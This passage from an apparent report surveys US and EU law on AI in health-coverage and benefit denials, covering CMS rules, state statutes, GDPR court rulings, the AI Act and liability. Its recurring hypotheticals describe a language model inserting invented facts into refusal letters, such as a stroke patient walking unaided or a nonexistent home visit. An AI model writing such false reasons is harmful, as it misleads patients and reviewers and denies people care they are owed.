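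CMS has the weakest excuse because it chose the vendors, set their pay, approved the form of the letters and waived legal provisions that might have restricted who could do the reviews. The judge in the New York grants case held that, for constitutional purposes, the government is responsible for the AI classifications it adopts, and the same reasoning applies to an agency that binds its contractors to a vendor's decision. If the patient won her appeal, Medicare would pay for the injection, but she would be unlikely to receive anything for months of pain because the government has consented to few claims for damages.

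WISeR has one advantage over the British asylum system, where the Home Office struggled to learn from appeals. A successful appeal under WISeR automatically costs the vendor money, so the company that made the mistake has a reason to notice it. But this incentive applies only when the outcome changes. If the injection was rightly refused but the letter contained a false reason, the vendor keeps its payment.

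A patient whose letter never arrives is worse off than one who receives a false reason. Her doctor may not know that there is anything to resubmit, and she has no denied claim to appeal. The 459 people waiting for letters in New Jersey had to rely on CMS to notice the backlog and enforce its contract with Genzeon.

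## American rules on AI in coverage denials

Suppose a woman is recovering from a stroke in a rehabilitation hospital, and her doctor asks her health plan to pay for another 14 days. The plan's software predicts that patients like her are ready to go home. A clinician at the plan refuses the request, and a language model drafts a letter explaining that the plan refused because she "can walk 50 metres without help". According to her chart, she can walk only while a therapist holds her.

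No single American law governs this refusal. Her rights depend on who pays for her care and sometimes on where she lives.

### One refusal, four kinds of coverage

She would have the clearest federal protection under a Medicare Advantage plan. Under rules from 2023 and guidance from 2024, the insurer may not use an algorithm that ignores her individual circumstances to decide whether care is medically necessary, and a health professional must review the refusal, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The guidance requires the decision to draw on the "individual patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations, or clinical notes", as quoted in MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), so the insurer may not refuse care based only on a prediction that she should be home by now. It also may not use AI to change its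 coverage criteria over time or to apply unpublished criteria. State laws on AI would not help her, because federal standards displace nearly all state law on these plans.

Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, often covers them through private managed care plans. Federal rules require these plans to have "an individual who has appropriate expertise" make any decision to refuse care or approve less than the doctor requested. "An individual" presumably means a human, but the rule does not mention automation. No equivalent rule applies to fee-for-service Medicaid, where the state pays hospitals directly.

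If a patient or her employer buys a policy from an insurer, state insurance law applies, so her protection depends on whether her state has passed a law on AI. Most workers with employer coverage are instead in self-insured plans, in which the employer pays medical claims itself and hires a company only to process them. ERISA, the federal law on employer plans, generally exempts self-insured plans from state insurance laws but entitles patients to a "full and fair" review. According to KFF, no regulation or guidance yet explains what "full and fair" means when a plan uses AI. In either kind of private plan, a patient can ask an independent body to review the refusal after appealing to the plan.

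### A specific reason can still be false

Since 1 January 2026, federal regulations have required many payers to give the doctor "a specific reason for the denial" when they refuse prior authorization (eCFR, *Prior authorization requirements*). The requirement applies to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and plans on the federal insurance marketplace, but not to requests for drugs. ERISA already required employer plans to give specific reasons.

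CMS declined to define "specific reason" in the regulation and gave examples instead. Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* quotes them. A payer can refer to a plan provision, cite its coverage criteria, explain how the documents failed to support the treatment, or describe why the treatment is unnecessary. CMS also commented that the payer must tell the doctor enough to know what to do next, such as appeal or send more information, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Final Rule Impacts Payers’ Approval and Denial Practices*.

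The false sentence about walking 50 metres would probably satisfy the rule, because it is more specific than a citation of coverage criteria and the doctor can tell from it to send the therapist's notes. The rule does some good even here, since a vaguer letter would have hidden the mistake. But a plan could also comply more easily by using a model that writes detailed letters, whether or not the details are true.

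The doctor's position is worse if the clinician refused for another reason, such as that the woman could have the same therapy at home. The doctor would send evidence about her walking, and the plan could refuse again for the reason it never disclosed. A regulator could argue that such a letter fails CMS's test because it leads the doctor to gather the wrong evidence. That argument relies on CMS's comments, because the regulation itself does not require the reason to be accurate.

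### What Washington dropped and what it has proposed

In 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule to stop Medicare Advantage plans from using AI in ways that discriminate against members. CMS left it out of the final regulations in April 2025, along with a clearer definition of insurers' internal criteria and a requirement for more detailed reporting of denials. Patil and Graham note in *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* that the agency promised to keep considering whether AI needs further rules.

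The abandoned rule may be a smaller loss than it seems. Federal regulations under the Affordable Care Act already prohibit discrimination through tools that support decisions about care, and the federal health department has confirmed that this includes prior authorization tools, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025). The rule would also have done little about an invented fact in one patient's letter.

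In April 2026 CMS (2026) proposed extending its prior authorization rules to drugs from October 2027 and making payers publish more about refusals. Payers currently publish percentages, including the share of appeals that succeed. The proposal would add the number of requests and the number of refusals upheld on appeal. Readers could then work out how many refusals people appealed, the figure missing from the argument over UnitedHealth's supposed 90% error rate. The official summary does not mention AI, and the new figures would not separate refusals that involved AI from the rest. CMS accepted comments until 15 June.

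### MACPAC's four recommendations

MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, interviewed states, plans, software vendors, doctors' representatives and patient advocates for its June 2026 report. All the states and plans reported using automation, most often fixed rules that compare a request with clinical criteria. Those that automated decisions said their tools only approve requests or refer them to a clinician. One state, however, automatically refuses requests for administrative reasons, such as missing information, and tells the doctor to resubmit.

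The commission wants CMS to state explicitly that a qualified person must review and authorise every refusal on medical grounds, including those that software proposes. It wants a new regulation to extend this requirement to fee-for-service Medicaid. It also recommends federal guidance on how states can use their existing audits and annual reports to oversee automation, and new contract terms requiring plans to disclose which tools they use and how they test them.

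Requiring human review would mostly formalize what plans say they already do. Disclosure might change more, because no interviewee described routine state oversight of plans' automation. States may notice a tool only when approval or denial rates change sharply. A patient advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in one state's algorithm had led to denials for many people. Plans that had to disclose their testing might find such an error sooner.

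The proposals would help less with the stroke patient's letter. MACPAC itself warns that human review can fail if reviewers are not thorough or if the software presents a case in a way that encourages them to agree. The outside organisations that review Medicaid plans do not have to assess whether denials were clinically appropriate, and none of the recommendations would require anyone to compare denial letters with patients' charts. The recommendations are also not binding unless CMS or the states adopt them.

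### Five state laws compared

More than a dozen states now have rules on AI in coverage decisions, and seven passed laws in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Most of these laws concern utilization review, an insurer's check of whether care is medically necessary. The wording varies among five of them: the California Legislature's *California SB 1120* (2024); a 2025 act of the Texas Legislature; the Illinois General Assembly's *Utilization review program registration*; the Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026), effective 1 October 2026; and the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026), effective January 2027.

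| State | Who may deny | Data the tool must use | Disclosure of AI | Audit access | Accuracy review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A licensed physician or competent professional; the tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care | The patient's history, circumstances and record; not "solely" a group dataset | In written policies, available to the public on request | Regulators can inspect the tool | Periodic |
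| Texas | An automated system may not "make, wholly or partly" a denial | No rule | No rule | The commissioner may inspect "at any time" | No rule |
| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer"; an algorithm may refer cases for possible denial | "Objective, evidence-based criteria" that physicians set | In policies filed with the regulator | No specific right; companies register every two years | Physicians verify results before new criteria apply and after errors |
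| Alabama | "Always" a physician or competent professional | The patient's history, circumstances and record; no reliance on "a group dataset" | Prominently, in the insurer's policies | No specific right; insurers certify compliance yearly | Periodic |
| Utah | A person who uses "independent medical judgment" | No rule | To the regulator, network doctors and every member, and on the website | No rule | No rule |

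Small differences in wording could determine which AI tools insurers may use. UnitedHealth's nH Predict, as the plaintiffs describe it, compares a patient's details with other patients' records. California's rule on data would probably allow this, because the mixture is not "solely" group data. Alabama insurers must certify that their AI "does not rely on a group dataset". Read literally, that would rule out almost any program that learned from other patients. Regulators will probably read it more narrowly, because otherwise the act would have few AI tools left to govern.

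Illinois's rules on accuracy are the most precise, since they specify who must check the tool and when. But the physicians there verify only that the results match the criteria and do not check denial letters against patients' charts. Alabama insurers can satisfy the act's requirements with an attestation from a representative, who may reasonably rely on information from a vendor.

California, Texas and Illinois define AI to include fixed rules, whereas Alabama defines it as a system capable of improving with experience. Alabama's limits on what data AI may use would therefore not apply to a fixed formula like the one that produced Michigan's fraud findings.

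KFF also points out that these laws do not necessarily cover administrative refusals. If the reason given in the stroke patient's letter had been that her policy excludes the hospital, many states' rules on human review might not have applied, even if the policy contained no such exclusion.

### When a clinician signs an AI draft

A ban on denials "solely" by AI does not prevent a clinician from signing a reason that AI wrote. A committee's draft in the Texas Legislature, *S.B. No. 815* (2025), would have gone further by barring reviewers from using an automated system "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. It would also have required insurers to tell patients whether AI had played any part in their claim. The enacted law dropped both provisions. It prohibits using such a system to "make, wholly or partly" a denial and allows AI for "administrative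 support".

An insurer could argue that drafting a letter is administrative support and that lawmakers deliberately removed the ban on assistance. The patient could reply that the word "partly" must have some effect, and that the model made at least part of the decision if it supplied the only ground for refusal and the clinician merely signed. Her argument is good on those facts but weak if the clinician decided first and used the model only to word the refusal.

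Illinois expressly allows an algorithm to refer a case for possible denial. Alabama's act requires clinicians to be competent to evaluate AI recommendations, which implies that they will receive them. Neither law prohibits AI drafting, which is already close to ordinary practice. MACPAC reports that states use generative AI to summarise clinical reviewers' notes when they respond to appeals.

The laws differ more in what the clinician must do before signing. California requires the clinician to review and consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances, so signing without opening the chart breaks the rule. Utah requires the reviewer to exercise independent judgment and not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". A reviewer who read an AI summary and one page of notes might satisfy the second requirement, but the judgment would be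 harder to call independent. None of the five laws sets a minimum review time or requires the insurer to record which documents the clinician opened, so a patient may be unable to prove a violation.

### Does the reason have to match the file?

None of the five laws expressly requires the facts in a refusal letter to match the patient's file, but some require more than a plausible reason. California requires a clear explanation of "the reasons for the plan's decision", and Texas requires the "principal reasons" and the clinical basis. Utah has the strongest wording, requiring insurers to provide a "detailed and specific explanation that explains why the determination was made".

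How far this helps the stroke patient depends on how the sentence about walking got into her letter. If the clinician believed a false AI summary, the letter correctly reports why the plan refused her, and the plan has arguably met Utah's duty to explain. Her better argument would be that the clinician did not meet California's requirement to consider her actual condition. If the clinician refused because the patient could have therapy at home, and the model then added the sentence about walking, the review may have been sound. Utah's wording would then help her more, because the letter does not explain why the plan refused. Both arguments come from the text of the laws, and a regulator might accept any letter that contains a reason.

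California has a more practical safeguard, which requires a refusal sent to the doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The stroke patient's doctor could call and ask which chart entry shows that she walks unaided. WISeR letters need not name the clinician. Washington State's 2026 law requires insurers to disclose the reviewer's credentials to both patient and doctor, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

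### Who enforces the rules

Regulators enforce these state laws, and none of the five gives patients a new right to sue. California can impose a penalty for each failure, and a health plan's wilful violation is a crime, according to a legislative summary of *SB 1120*. The penalties go into a state fund. In Illinois, the regulator first issues a corrective plan and can later order a company to stop, but the company may keep operating until a final decision.

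Alabama's regulator can order an insurer to correct its procedures. For repeat violations that amount to a general business practice, it can fine the insurer up to US$5,000 or suspend its licence. The maximum fine is less than Gene Lokken's family paid for two weeks of nursing care after UnitedHealth stopped covering it, so only the threat of suspension is likely to deter a large insurer.

An appeal is usually the patient's quickest remedy. According to KFF, every state also has a general law against unfair or deceptive practices, and some states let consumers sue under it. A letter with an invented fact might count as deceptive, but the patient would have to show that the law covers insurers' decisions and that no federal law overrides it.

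Reporting rules let regulators look for patterns that patients cannot see. Washington insurers must report the share of their prior authorization refusals made with the aid of AI. Maryland requires quarterly figures on refusals, including the type of service and whether the insurer used AI, and its commissioner can investigate significant increases (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). The Washington figures will mean little unless insurers agree on what counts as aid. One insurer might count every refusal in which AI summarised the chart, while another might count only those in which AI recommended the outcome.

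### The insurance commissioners' model bulletin

States without a special statute may still have guidance. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the states' insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin that each state can issue as its own. At least 25 states had done so by April 2026. The bulletin applies to all state-regulated insurance, including car and home policies.

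The bulletin reminds insurers that existing law, including the rules on unfair trade practices and discrimination, applies to decisions that AI makes or supports. Insurers should adopt written policies on their use of AI and controls against harmful errors. Regulators can ask how an insurer or its vendor developed and tested a system and what results it produced. An insurer cannot refuse to answer just because another company built the tool.

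But the bulletin does not require a physician to decide the stroke patient's case, and it does not give her a new way to challenge the refusal. If her letter is false, the regulator still has to find an existing insurance law that the insurer broke. The commissioners are piloting a tool to help regulators evaluate insurers' AI. Their association surveyed 93 health insurers in 16 states, and 84% reported using AI or machine learning for some task.

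### The gap in employer plans

Neither the bulletin nor most state statutes apply to self-insured plans, in which the employer pays claims itself. Two people with the same insurer's name on their cards could therefore have different rights if one's employer buys insurance and the other's self-insures.

Illinois has tried to narrow the gap with a law that exempts self-insured plans but applies to anyone who conducts utilization review for them. Since employers usually hire a company for this work, the rule could protect many workers. It could also face a legal challenge. KFF expects ERISA to displace state AI laws that relate to claims review, and courts are still deciding whether similar state laws on pharmacy benefits apply to self-insured plans.

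Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization refusals that involve clinical questions. An insurer could use the same procedure for its self-insured customers, which may be simpler than running two systems. But the pledge is voluntary, so a worker whose plan doesn't follow it would have to rely on ERISA, as the patients suing Cigna have done, or hope that the Labor Department takes up the case.

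### Overriding state laws

The Trump administration wants fewer state rules on AI. Republicans in Congress tried and failed in 2025 to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration's 2026 *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommends that Congress override "cumbersome" state laws but keep general ones that protect consumers and prevent fraud. The framework does not itself override any state law.

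If Congress overrides state AI laws, which rules survive will depend largely on how it defines a law about AI. California's rule that only a licensed professional may refuse care on medical grounds has a good chance of surviving because it applies to every refusal and doesn't mention software. The state's requirement to open algorithms to inspection is more likely to be overridden. The Texas ban is also more likely to be overridden because it applies specifically to automated systems.

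Insurers have a reasonable case for uniform rules. A Medicaid plan representative told MACPAC that each state has its own procedure for approving new technology, and that these procedures take considerable time and resources. A company may have to treat the same fixed formula as regulated software in Texas but not in Alabama. Some plans and states hesitate to adopt automation because later federal rules could force them to rebuild it. If they hold back, patients may wait longer for approvals that software could have given immediately.

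These complaints support common definitions and testing standards more than removing the states' protections. One state representative suggested a federal minimum that states could build on. Insurers would still face some variation in the rules, but the minimum would guarantee every patient the same basic review. Some plans don't want even that much federal regulation. Another representative warned that it could hold back innovations that shorten approval times.

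Overriding state rules without replacing them would leave the stroke patient with little more protection than a worker in a self-insured plan has now. She could still appeal and ask for an independent review, but her state might no longer be able to inspect the software that predicted she was ready to go home.

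## European rules on explanation and liability

For most of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning computer model to look for fraud in claims for childcare benefit, a means-tested daycare subsidy for parents. The officials who reviewed the flagged families could not explain the suspicion because the system showed them no grounds for it. The affair led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021 and has cost the state billions of euros. It happened even though people in the European Union already had a right to ask for the logic behind automated decisions about them.

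### A score without grounds

The tax authority had profiled applicants since 2013, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe*. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Accounts differ on how nationality affected the score. Ignacio Cofone's *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning* states that dual nationality raised it, and Thompson's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* (2024) adds that a "foreign-sounding name" did too. The Dutch data protection authority, which investigated in 2020, described the indicator as whether the applicant was a Dutch national, which would mean that a parent with Dutch and Moroccan passports counted as Dutch. On any of these accounts, the tax authority treated origin as a sign of dishonesty,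 and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the result discrimination.

An official with a specific doubt, for example about an invoice, can ask the parent about it, but one who knows only that a family has a high score has to ask for everything and see what is missing. Anything missing could be very expensive for the parent, because until 2019 the authority and the courts read the benefit rules as all or nothing. Suppose daycare cost €12,000 a year and the benefit covered €10,000. If the parent could prove payment of only €1,900 of her €2,000 share, the authority could reclaim the full €10,000.

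The reason in her letter, a missing proof of payment, could therefore be true and, as the courts then read the law, sufficient. It did not explain why the authority had examined her rather than her neighbour. The model was also not the only reason families were investigated, since the authority examined many because it suspected their childcare agency. According to BTW Media, a parliamentary committee also blamed rigid legislation and harsh administration, and concluded that parents had had no real chance. A better explanation of the score would have exposed the discrimination but left the all-or-nothing rule in place.

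Cofone counts more than 26,000 wrongly accused families. In December 2020 the government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, or €780 million for 26,000 families. It had set aside €500 million earlier that year. Parents with larger losses can claim more, and their children receive separate payments of up to €10,000. Official estimates of the total cost later passed €5 billion. BTW Media reports that auditors still find delays and complicated procedures. The data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, but the fine only moved money between public accounts.

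### Defending the inference

Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues that AI does not relieve courts and agencies of the duty to defend their reasoning, and sometimes makes that duty harder to meet. His essay draws on a forthcoming paper about "legitimate inference", and the Dutch case shows why inference is useful to focus on. The authority's data on a parent's nationality may have been correct, and the model may have calculated her score exactly as its designers intended, but nobody could defend the inference from foreign nationality to suspected fraud.

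Testing a model's accuracy does not settle whether an agency may suspect a person because of a group's error rate. Even if foreign nationals had made more errors on their forms, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, the authority could not lawfully have treated each of them as a suspect. To defend this kind of inference, an agency has to know which characteristics raised the score and why they are a fair basis for suspicion. Officials who see only the score cannot defend the inference, even if they read the rest of the file carefully.

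One objection is that the law has never required an account of the mental process behind an official's decision. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, a reply to other scholars in the journal Internet Policy Review, argues that explanation in administrative law exists to justify a decision, not to explain the person or machine that made it. On this view, an official's private motives may be arbitrary as long as the institution can give reasons good enough to support the outcome.

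Reviewing only the stated grounds for a decision works badly when the cause of the decision is itself unlawful. The Dutch tax authority could often point to a missing receipt when it demanded repayment of childcare benefits, and judges who looked only at the receipt upheld its demands for years. To challenge a review, a parent needed to know what had caused it. Much judicial review does consider only the stated grounds, and applying the same standard to software avoids demanding more of it than of people. But an agency can document a model's inputs more easily than an official's thoughts, so it has less excuse for leaving them out of the explanation.

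### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Article 15 gives a person who is subject to such a decision the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". EU law had contained a similar right since 1995, but it is of little use to parents who don't know that a model selected them.

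In a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for agencies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions simply by having an official sign the letter. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision to refuse the loan and that SCHUFA itself made no decisions.

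The court held that calculating the score is itself the automated decision when another party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the ruling. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every instance. If the court had ruled the other way, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not calculate it.

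### What a meaningful explanation contains

The second ruling began when an Austrian phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet CK's credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the check. When she tried to enforce that finding, another Austrian court asked what exactly the company had to tell her.

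In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data from the company that processed it. A complex formula or a description of every computing step would not be enough, because she would not understand either. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. According to the court's press release, the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision.

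A company cannot simply refuse to explain a decision because the explanation contains trade secrets. According to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests, in closed proceedings if necessary. By contrast, UnitedHealth's members could not obtain nH Predict's source code or data, even through their lawyers.

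Because of the words "actually applied", an explanation that reads well but does not describe what happened to CK's data would not meet the standard. Of the rules described so far, this one comes closest to requiring a faithful reason, but it applies only if there was an automated decision.

### An official signs the refusal

Suppose the man with the spinal injury lived in an EU country, a program's score led to his refusal, and an official signed the AI-drafted letter. Whether Article 22 applies to the score depends on what officials usually do with it, though the court did not set a percentage of decisions that must follow the score. If officials refuse 98 of every 100 people below the cut-off, he has a strong argument that they draw strongly on it. If they approve 30 of every 100 after reading the file, the agency can reasonably say that a human decides.

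SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another for use in a contract, so the agency could argue that the ruling does not cover its own internal program. The reasoning should still apply, because the ruling depended on how much influence the score had. European data protection regulators have also long advised that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome.

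If Article 22 applies, the agency would have to tell the applicant about his score. It might explain that living with a relative lowered his score by 12 points and that he missed the cut-off by 5. He could then argue that his relative works nights and cannot help him wash. Citing his late form would not be an adequate explanation, because the program did not measure lateness. The automated refusal could still be lawful under Article 22, because a country may authorise automated benefit decisions. Dutch law authorises automated decisions for public tasks, except where they are based on profiling.

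These rules are harder to apply to the language model. If the official decided first and used the model only to write the letter, the model made no decision, and the imaginary visit of 3 March is a problem of accuracy. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets the applicant demand a correction. If the model processed the file and recommended refusal, and officials nearly always accept its recommendations, the SCHUFA ruling should apply much as it does to a score. Neither ruling covers a summary that leaves out an important page, which can determine the outcome without recommending one.

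It is also unclear what the "principles actually applied" are when a language model proposes a refusal. The agency can disclose the prompt and the documents it supplied. It could also run the case again without the late form and see whether the proposal changes, which resembles the comparison the court suggested. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, the agency would have to repeat this comparison many times.

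### Public benefits under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by their intended use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, such as healthcare, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. The list would have covered the Dutch model. It also covers tools for examining asylum, visa and residence applications.

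An agency that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The system must let these people understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. The agency must follow the vendor's instructions, ensure that its input data are relevant, and tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them. A public body must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must cover who might suffer harm, how humans will supervise the system and where people can complain.

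The Dutch authority would have struggled to pass such an assessment honestly, because it would have had to explain how officials could supervise a score they did not understand. The logging duty is weaker. Agencies must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, but a benefit dispute can easily last longer, and the Dutch authority reclaimed benefits from years earlier. The logs also do not show which pages the official opened, since they record what the system did.

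Drafting and summarising tools may avoid these duties entirely. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed or only prepares for an assessment. A vendor could argue that its tool only improves the wording of a finished decision, or that a summary is only preparation. The second argument resembles the Canadian immigration department's claim that summaries are clerical work. The exemption does not cover profiling, so it would not have helped the Dutch authority, but summarising a medical report is not obviously profiling.

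Vendors that rely on the exemption from high-risk classification must document their assessment and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the requirement that the database entry include a summary of why the vendor considers the system not to be high-risk. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but a refused claimant or a journalist can learn from the database only that a vendor claimed the exemption, not how it justified the claim.

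If an agency changes a general chatbot's intended purpose to a listed one, and the system becomes high-risk as a result, the agency takes on the duties of the provider, the company that would normally have to test and document the system. The agency cannot avoid these duties by arguing that the chatbot's maker never intended that use. An official who asked ChatGPT whether people qualify for housing benefit could therefore give the agency duties it had not planned for.

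### The right in Article 86

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right covers decisions with a human in the loop, and the vendor does not answer requests but must give the deployer the information it needs to answer them.

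The right in Article 86 therefore avoids the argument about what "solely" means. The man with the spinal injury would have to show only that the agency based its decision on the score, not how often officials accept the score. But he might learn less, because an agency could describe the system's role as "supporting the official's assessment" and list the main elements without saying how the program weighed them. Article 86 does not repeat the Court of Justice's phrase about principles actually applied, although a court could read "meaningful" in the same way.

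The right to an explanation also depends on the system being high-risk. If the vendor of the drafting tool successfully claims the exemption, the man can ask about the score but not about the model that invented the visit, even though the drafting tool is the one most likely to make up facts.

### Does the insurance entry cover refused claims?

Annex III also lists AI for "risk assessment and pricing" in life and health insurance. This entry clearly applies to an insurer that uses AI to set a diabetic customer's premium, but probably not to one that uses it to decide whether her policy covers a hospital stay, because insurers normally assess risk and set prices before a policy begins, and the entry does not mention claims. The two terms together describe how an insurer decides whom to accept and what to charge, so she would be stretching the wording if she argued that a program estimating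 whether her claim is fraudulent is assessing a risk.

The patient may have a better argument under the high-risk list's entry on public benefits, which covers healthcare services and systems used on behalf of public authorities. A German sickness fund is a public body, so a program like nH Predict would probably be high-risk if a fund used it. The same program could fall outside the list if a company selling private supplementary cover used it. The outcome is less certain in a country where private insurers run the compulsory scheme. Where the list does not apply, the GDPR still protects the patient, and it restricts fully automated decisions more tightly when they are based on health data.

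### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. Standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the standards only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The dates for a benefits or insurance system on the list now depend on its age:

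| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| First marketed or used from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Older, with a significant design change after that date | When the design changes |
| Older and unchanged, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Older and unchanged, private use only | No fixed date |

All copies of a model count as the same age. If a vendor lawfully sold one copy of an eligibility program in November 2027, an agency could start using another copy in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. This gives vendors a reason to release early and change little, which is a problem if the design is faulty.

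Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the provision that makes the listed uses high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so an agency could argue that no listed system is legally high-risk yet. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list. The agency seems to have the better argument, particularly for older systems, which the Act largely exempts until they change or their deadline arrives. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

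Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes to the Act more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only postponed the problem. She objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. For someone denied a benefit in 2028, the delay may be the larger problem, because the agency may be using a system that does not yet have to meet those requirements.

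### Who pays for a refused benefit

Compensation is separate from the right to an explanation. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation from the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data. In automated administrative decisions, the controller is the agency. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that distress can count as damage however minor it is, but that a breach without damage gives no right to compensation.

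The claimant therefore has to show that the breach caused a loss. If the false visit of 3 March led to the refusal, the man can argue that he lost the care because of the agency's inaccurate data. If the official refused him because of the score and the visit played no part, the false sentence did him little harm beyond the distress of reading it. If the refusal was correct and the agency only failed to explain it, the agency may owe him nothing. The vendor, if it only processes data for the agency, is liable only when it breaks its own duties under the GDPR or goes beyond the agency's instructions.

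People more often claim the value of a lost benefit under national law on state liability, which varies by country. In the Netherlands, a decision that a court has annulled is generally treated as unlawful when claiming damages, so the claimant does not have to identify a careless official. German law normally requires the official to have been at fault, though the state pays. In both countries, people are expected to challenge the decision in time. Many Dutch parents had lost their cases or never appealed, and a court would ordinarily treat those decisions as lawful. This is one reason the state had to set up special compensation schemes. EU law also allows a claim when a state's sufficiently serious breach of an EU right directly causes a loss.

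In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Even if adopted, the directive might not have covered a refusal that an official had considered and signed, because the proposal's preamble excluded damage from a human decision in which the AI had only given information or advice.

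The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A person can claim against the manufacturer of a defective product without proving fault, but only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or the loss of personal data files. According to the preamble, purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

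A parent who wrongly loses €10,000 in childcare benefit therefore has no claim against the software company under the directive. Neither does a family that pays for a nursing home after a false refusal, unless the refusal also caused an injury. If a man who was refused help falls while washing alone and breaks his hip, the directive covers this kind of damage, and his claim could include earnings lost because of the injury. The same is true of a parent who develops diagnosed depression after a false accusation of fraud.

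Each would still have to prove that a defect in the software caused the harm, though a court can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume some of what they must prove. The official's signature would not by itself reduce the company's liability, because the directive lets the victim recover in full even when a third party contributed to the damage. The company's best defence may be that the letter is only information. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper that printed a harmful health tip was not a defective product, and the new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product. The claimant would answer that the defect is in the program that produced the false sentence. No court has yet decided whether this distinction between program and information applies to a language model, whose product is text.

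## Experiments on whether AI reasons are true and whether reviewers notice

Researchers can test whether the case file supports a reason written by an AI system, whether the reason matches what produced the output, and whether the person who receives it could use it to change the outcome. The letter refusing home care to the man with the spinal injury shows why one test is not enough. The file does not support the letter's reference to a visit on 3 March. The file confirms that his form was late, but the lateness did not cause the refusal. Sending his next form on time would not help him, because his score would still be below the cut-off.

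Most of the experiments use invented or simplified cases, because a tester has to know the right answer in advance.

### Letters written from a complete file

Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write letters asking insurers to approve a treatment for each of 45 invented patients. Each model received the same facts about each patient, including every earlier treatment with its dose, duration and result. Doctors send such letters to insurers, but the task resembles drafting an insurer's refusal because the model has to turn a patient's file into a reasoned argument. Awan and Raza searched the 135 letters for made-up drugs, clinical trials, test values, diagnosis codes and insurer policies, and found none.

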